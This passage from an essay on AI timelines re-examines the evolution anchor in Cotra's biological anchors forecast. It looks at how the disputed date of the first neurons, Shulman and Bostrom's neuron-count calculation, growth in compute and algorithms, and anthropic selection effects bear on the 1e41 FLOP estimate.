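The disputes about comb jellies, sponges and placozoans have little effect on the compute figure. Moving the first neurons from the last common ancestor of living animals to the split between cnidarians and bilaterians changes the total by 3% on Carlisle's clock, and by 5% on the older clock that uses the Chuar Group as its maximum. Switching between the two clocks changes the total by 21 to 24%, which is still less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

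### Rounding and the other inputs

Cotra rounded the time to 1e16 seconds, or 317 million years, so she did not use any of the totals in the table. Taken literally, her figure would start the count in the Carboniferous period, about 200 million years after the oldest fossil brains. Rounding reduced her total by a factor of 1.89, which is slightly larger than the factor between the totals for the earliest and latest candidate dates.

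This was a reasonable simplification for such a rough estimate. Rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, any start date between about 100 and 1,002 Ma becomes 1e16 seconds, though a billion years only just rounds down. Cotra's result is therefore the same even though she writes "6e8 years" on one page and "~1 billion years" on the next.

The number of nematodes is much less certain than the start date. Cotra cites a range of 1e20 to 1e22, a factor of 100. The total rises from 3.2e40 FLOP with the oldest start date and the fewest nematodes to 1.7e42 FLOP with the youngest start date and the most nematodes. The second total is 54 times as large, even though it covers a period little more than half as long.

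The computation that each worm performs is also uncertain. Cotra estimates that the human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s and has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse. At the same rate, the 7,500 synapses of *C. elegans* would perform 7,500 to 75,000 FLOP/s. Her figure of 10,000 FLOP/s is near the bottom of that range. This tenfold range is several times wider than the range of dates, and a worm's synapses may also work quite differently from ours.

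Some published criticisms would change the total far more. In Ahuja and Schmidt's table, simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 1e60 FLOP, 19 orders of magnitude above the original estimate. At the other extreme, Nuño Sempere estimates that simulating an environment would take from 5e27 FLOP to 4e29 or more, and adding 4e29 to the original 1e41 would make no visible difference.

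### If early nervous systems did less

A constant rate probably exaggerates the effect of an early start. Cotra assumes that animals with tiny nervous systems have been about as numerous throughout the period as they are now. But nematodes are bilaterians, and even the loosest of Lole Durbin's clocks puts the last common ancestor of living bilaterians no earlier than 760 Ma. With a start date of 1,000 Ma, the formula therefore includes at least 240 million years before nematodes could have existed. For the constant rate to hold, other animals would have had to perform 1e25 FLOP/s during that time.

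Suppose instead that nervous systems before 540 Ma performed 1% as much computation per second as later ones. Starting at 1,000 Ma adds 460 million years, but at 1% of the rate these count for only 4.6 million. Compared with the 540 million years that follow, that is an increase of 0.85%. More generally, if the early rate is a fraction *r* of the later one, a start date of *T* Ma increases the total by

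*r* × (*T* − 540) ÷ 540.

The extra 460 million years add 85% to the compute figure only if the early rate of computation was as high as the later one. If the early rate was 10% of the later one, they add 8.5%.

The rate may have grown gradually instead of jumping at 540 Ma. If it doubled every 100 million years up to the present, starting the count at 1,000 Ma instead of 540 Ma would add 2.3% to the total. If it grew more slowly, by a factor of ten over the last 540 million years, the earlier start would add about 10%.

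Nobody has measured how much computation Ediacaran animals performed, so the 1% is only an illustration. But the early rate seems to have been low, because the groups that have the most neurons today did not exist before the Cambrian. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 1e25 neurons are alive at any time. They assign 1e24 to insects and the rest, as an allowance, to animals such as copepods (small crustaceans), birds, reptiles and mammals. 1e21 nematodes with the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* would have 3e23 neurons, or 3% of the total. If the seas before 540 Ma held that many neurons, and computation is proportional to neurons, an early start adds 2.6% to the compute figure.

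Early dates would matter more than the first table suggests only if early nervous systems performed more computation per second than later ones. Animals between 1,000 and 540 Ma would have needed to exceed the later average by 17% to double the total, and to perform more than ten times the later average to raise it by an order of magnitude. No fossil evidence suggests that they performed more computation than all later animals combined, though tiny animals could have crowded the seas until predators appeared and reduced their numbers.

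Early dates could also matter more if the anchor counted something besides the activity of neurons. Cotra mentions that simulating the DNA of ancestors with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. If simulating DNA took the same amount of computation for every animal and the number of animals stayed constant, this computation would accumulate evenly over time, and the oldest date would again give at most 1.85 times the total of the youngest.

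However, if the estimate counts DNA, there is little reason to start with neurons, because microbes have DNA too. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4e30 to 6e30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells) alive today. At one FLOP/s each, 5e30 microbes would perform 500,000 times as much computation per second as Cotra's nematodes. The number of organisms would then largely determine the estimate, and the date of the first neurons would hardly matter.

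### Shulman and Bostrom's calculation

Shulman and Bostrom calculated the computing speed needed to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, and their range was much wider than Cotra's. They assumed that each of the world's 1e19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 1e5. They considered this high, since many small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons.

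The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as that. Shulman and Bostrom say that a model representing whole groups of neurons together could use 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the very simple model, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

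We get the required speed by multiplying the compute per second for one neuron by 1e25 neurons and by 1e9, because the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. We then multiply that speed by the 3.16e7 seconds in a year to get a total we can compare with the evolution anchor.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
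| Groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3.2e41 to 3.2e42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 1e37 | 3.2e44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2e6 | 1.2e40 | 3.8e47 |
| Many compartments | 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 | 1.2e43 to 1.2e44 | 3.8e50 to 3.8e51 |

The paper gives a range of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches this calculation, but the lower end appears to be a thousand times too small. At 1e31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get 0.001 FLOP/s, or one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes of simulated time. Shulman and Bostrom may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice, but they do not show the steps.

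The correction helps their argument. They wrote that a century of Moore's law (the long-running growth in computer power) would not be enough to reach the required speed. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 1e16 FLOP/s, and computer power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 1e31 FLOP/s would take 100.5 years, only a few months more than a century, while reaching 1e34 would take about 120 years.

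The corrected lower end is 3.2e41 FLOP, the same as Cotra's formula for the evolution anchor gives for a billion years, because both calculations use 1e25 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom get that rate from 1e25 neurons at one FLOP/s each, while Cotra gets it from 1e21 worms at 10,000 FLOP/s each. The match is a coincidence, since the two calculations count different animals and assign different amounts of compute to a neuron's activity. With the very simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's method gives a total a thousand times as large.

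Replacing the billion years with 540 million would divide every total in the table by 1.85, while the choice of neuron model can change the total by ten orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom also thought that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection goes into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and in deadly environments animals often die before learning can help them. They could not say how much avoiding this waste would reduce the computation, and wrote that it might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

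### The difference in months

The 0.27 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.85, equals 4.6 months of growth in AI training compute at the recent rate. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for frontier language models is four- to sixfold growth a year, which gives 4.1 to 5.3 months.

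However, the models that use the most compute are not always the best. Epoch AI also notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Threefold growth over that period is about 1.55-fold a year, and at that rate compute would take about 17 months to grow by a factor of 1.85.

The effect on Cotra's overall forecast is smaller still. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, so moving it by 0.27 orders of magnitude moves the weighted average of her anchors by about 0.03. If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers that difference in about two weeks.

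The anchor of 1e41 FLOP is also far larger than any training run that companies have done. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out that developers often keep these figures private, so larger runs may exist. The anchor is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure, or 14.3 orders of magnitude above it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 1e41 FLOP would cost about 1e23 dollars, roughly a billion years of current world economic output.

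If training compute were to keep growing fivefold every year, it would take 20.8 years from Grok 4 to reach the total for a 540 Ma start and 21.2 years for a 1,000 Ma start.

Better algorithms should lower the requirement, since Cotra's estimate assumes the methods of 2020. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Six years at that rate would reduce 1e41 FLOP to 1.4e38, which is still about 270 billion times the compute of Grok 4. Progress measured on today's models may not carry over to a training method as wasteful as evolution. If it does, about seven months of progress would change the compute figure as much as the full range of disputed dates does.

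### How forecasters regard the anchor in 2026

Astral Codex Ten calls the biological anchors report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. It credits Cotra mainly with treating AI progress as steady growth in usable computation, not with the evolution anchor. It considers the most plausible anchor to be a model comparable to the human brain that learns tasks lasting hours to days. Removing all the other anchors barely changes the forecast. When John Crox put updated growth figures into a later model built on Cotra's, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

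Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn had already cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because he considered evolutionary algorithms inefficient. By 2023, they thought the biological anchors were less informative than two years earlier, because forecasters could now extrapolate from the performance of real AI systems.

Forecasters have since moved in that direction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists among its sources METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete and an index that combines many capability tests. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an AI timelines update that adds methods using revenue and "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work.

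Someone who doubts that current methods will be enough can still use the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound. Cotra's 90% confidence in that bound is too imprecise for a factor of 1.85 to change it.

### What a second origin of neurons would show

The number of times neurons evolved could matter more to the anchor than the date. The anchor counts the computation performed on one planet where evolution succeeded. If success usually takes many planets, repeating it could require far more computation than was performed on Earth.

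We cannot tell from our existence alone how lucky evolution was. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Even then, anyone intelligent enough to ask the question would live on one of those planets and find that every necessary step had succeeded in their own ancestry. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence we can see depends on our being here to see it. It applies to neurons in the human line because without them there would be no humans to study their evolution.

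The selection effect does not guarantee that the same thing evolved in other lineages, so convergence is better evidence that a step is easy. Shulman and Bostrom point to octopuses, crows and elephants, which all evolved complex learning and memory separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, so evolving an octopus's brain from that starting point probably did not take extraordinary luck.

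But all these animals inherited a nervous system from that ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems "evolved only once in Earth's history" and so might have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, nervous systems did not evolve only once, and neurons arose at least once outside the human line, where our existence did not require them.

In Ahuja and Schmidt's table, Ege Erdil's correction for this kind of luck raises the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 1e47 FLOP. A second origin of neurons would weaken the case for whatever part of the correction comes from the difficulty of evolving them, but not for the parts that come from earlier or later steps. Nobody has worked out how large that part is, but even a small share of six orders of magnitude would exceed the 0.27 orders of magnitude from the date.

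### How strong the inference is

Suppose, for illustration, that a second lineage has a 50% chance of evolving neurons if they are easy to evolve, and a one-in-a-million chance if they are hard. Learning that comb jellies evolved neurons separately would then multiply the odds that neurons are easy to evolve by 500,000. Learning that neurons evolved only once would only halve those odds, because even if neurons are easy to evolve, the second lineage would fail to evolve them half the time.

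A single origin may be weaker evidence than that. Shulman and Bostrom note that the first animals to evolve a nervous system might occupy the niches where another lineage might otherwise have evolved one. Neurons could then be easy to evolve and still appear only once.

The evidence about comb jellies is ambiguous, which greatly reduces the effect. Suppose their unusual nervous systems are three times as likely if neurons evolved twice as if they evolved once. If neurons are hard to evolve, a second origin almost never happens, so the evidence has the lower probability. If they are easy to evolve, its probability is the average of the two, which is twice as high, so the odds that neurons are easy to evolve only double. Shifting the odds by a factor anywhere near 500,000 would require almost complete certainty that comb jellies did not inherit their neurons.

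Even if neurons were proven to have evolved twice, both origins could have depended on the same luck. Comb jellies and humans inherited many of the same genes and probably similar secretory cells. Two origins would show that neurons were easy to evolve from that starting point, which might itself have been very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about eyes, which evolved in many lineages but use light-sensitive proteins and control genes from a common ancestor. Comb jellies and humans also evolved on the same planet, so any unusual advantage in its chemistry or climate would have helped both lineages.

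Comb jellies may also have evolved neurons in a way that later evolution could not build on. They have had at least half a billion years and have not evolved anything like an octopus's brain. This could be because their way of life never rewarded one, or because their nervous systems are hard to extend. If their nervous systems are hard to extend, the rare luck might be in evolving neurons that can be extended. Shulman allows for this in his slides, where he suggests that selection effects may have favoured a common ancestor with an easily extensible brain architecture.

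How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. All of them come from lineages that evolved intelligence, so evidence from other lineages is valuable. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Shulman and Bostrom show that this counts overwhelmingly against intelligence being extremely rare, even without evidence from animals, so a second origin of neurons would add very little.

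The start date also matters slightly to this argument. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a model in which intelligence requires several "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the Earth's habitable period. On planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over that period, however unlikely each one was. With seven hard steps in the Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, the typical gap would be about 690 million years. If neurons appeared at 540 Ma, the time since then is shorter than one typical gap, whereas if they appeared a billion years ago, it is about one and a half gaps. The earlier date therefore leaves somewhat more room for another hard step between the first neurons and humans.
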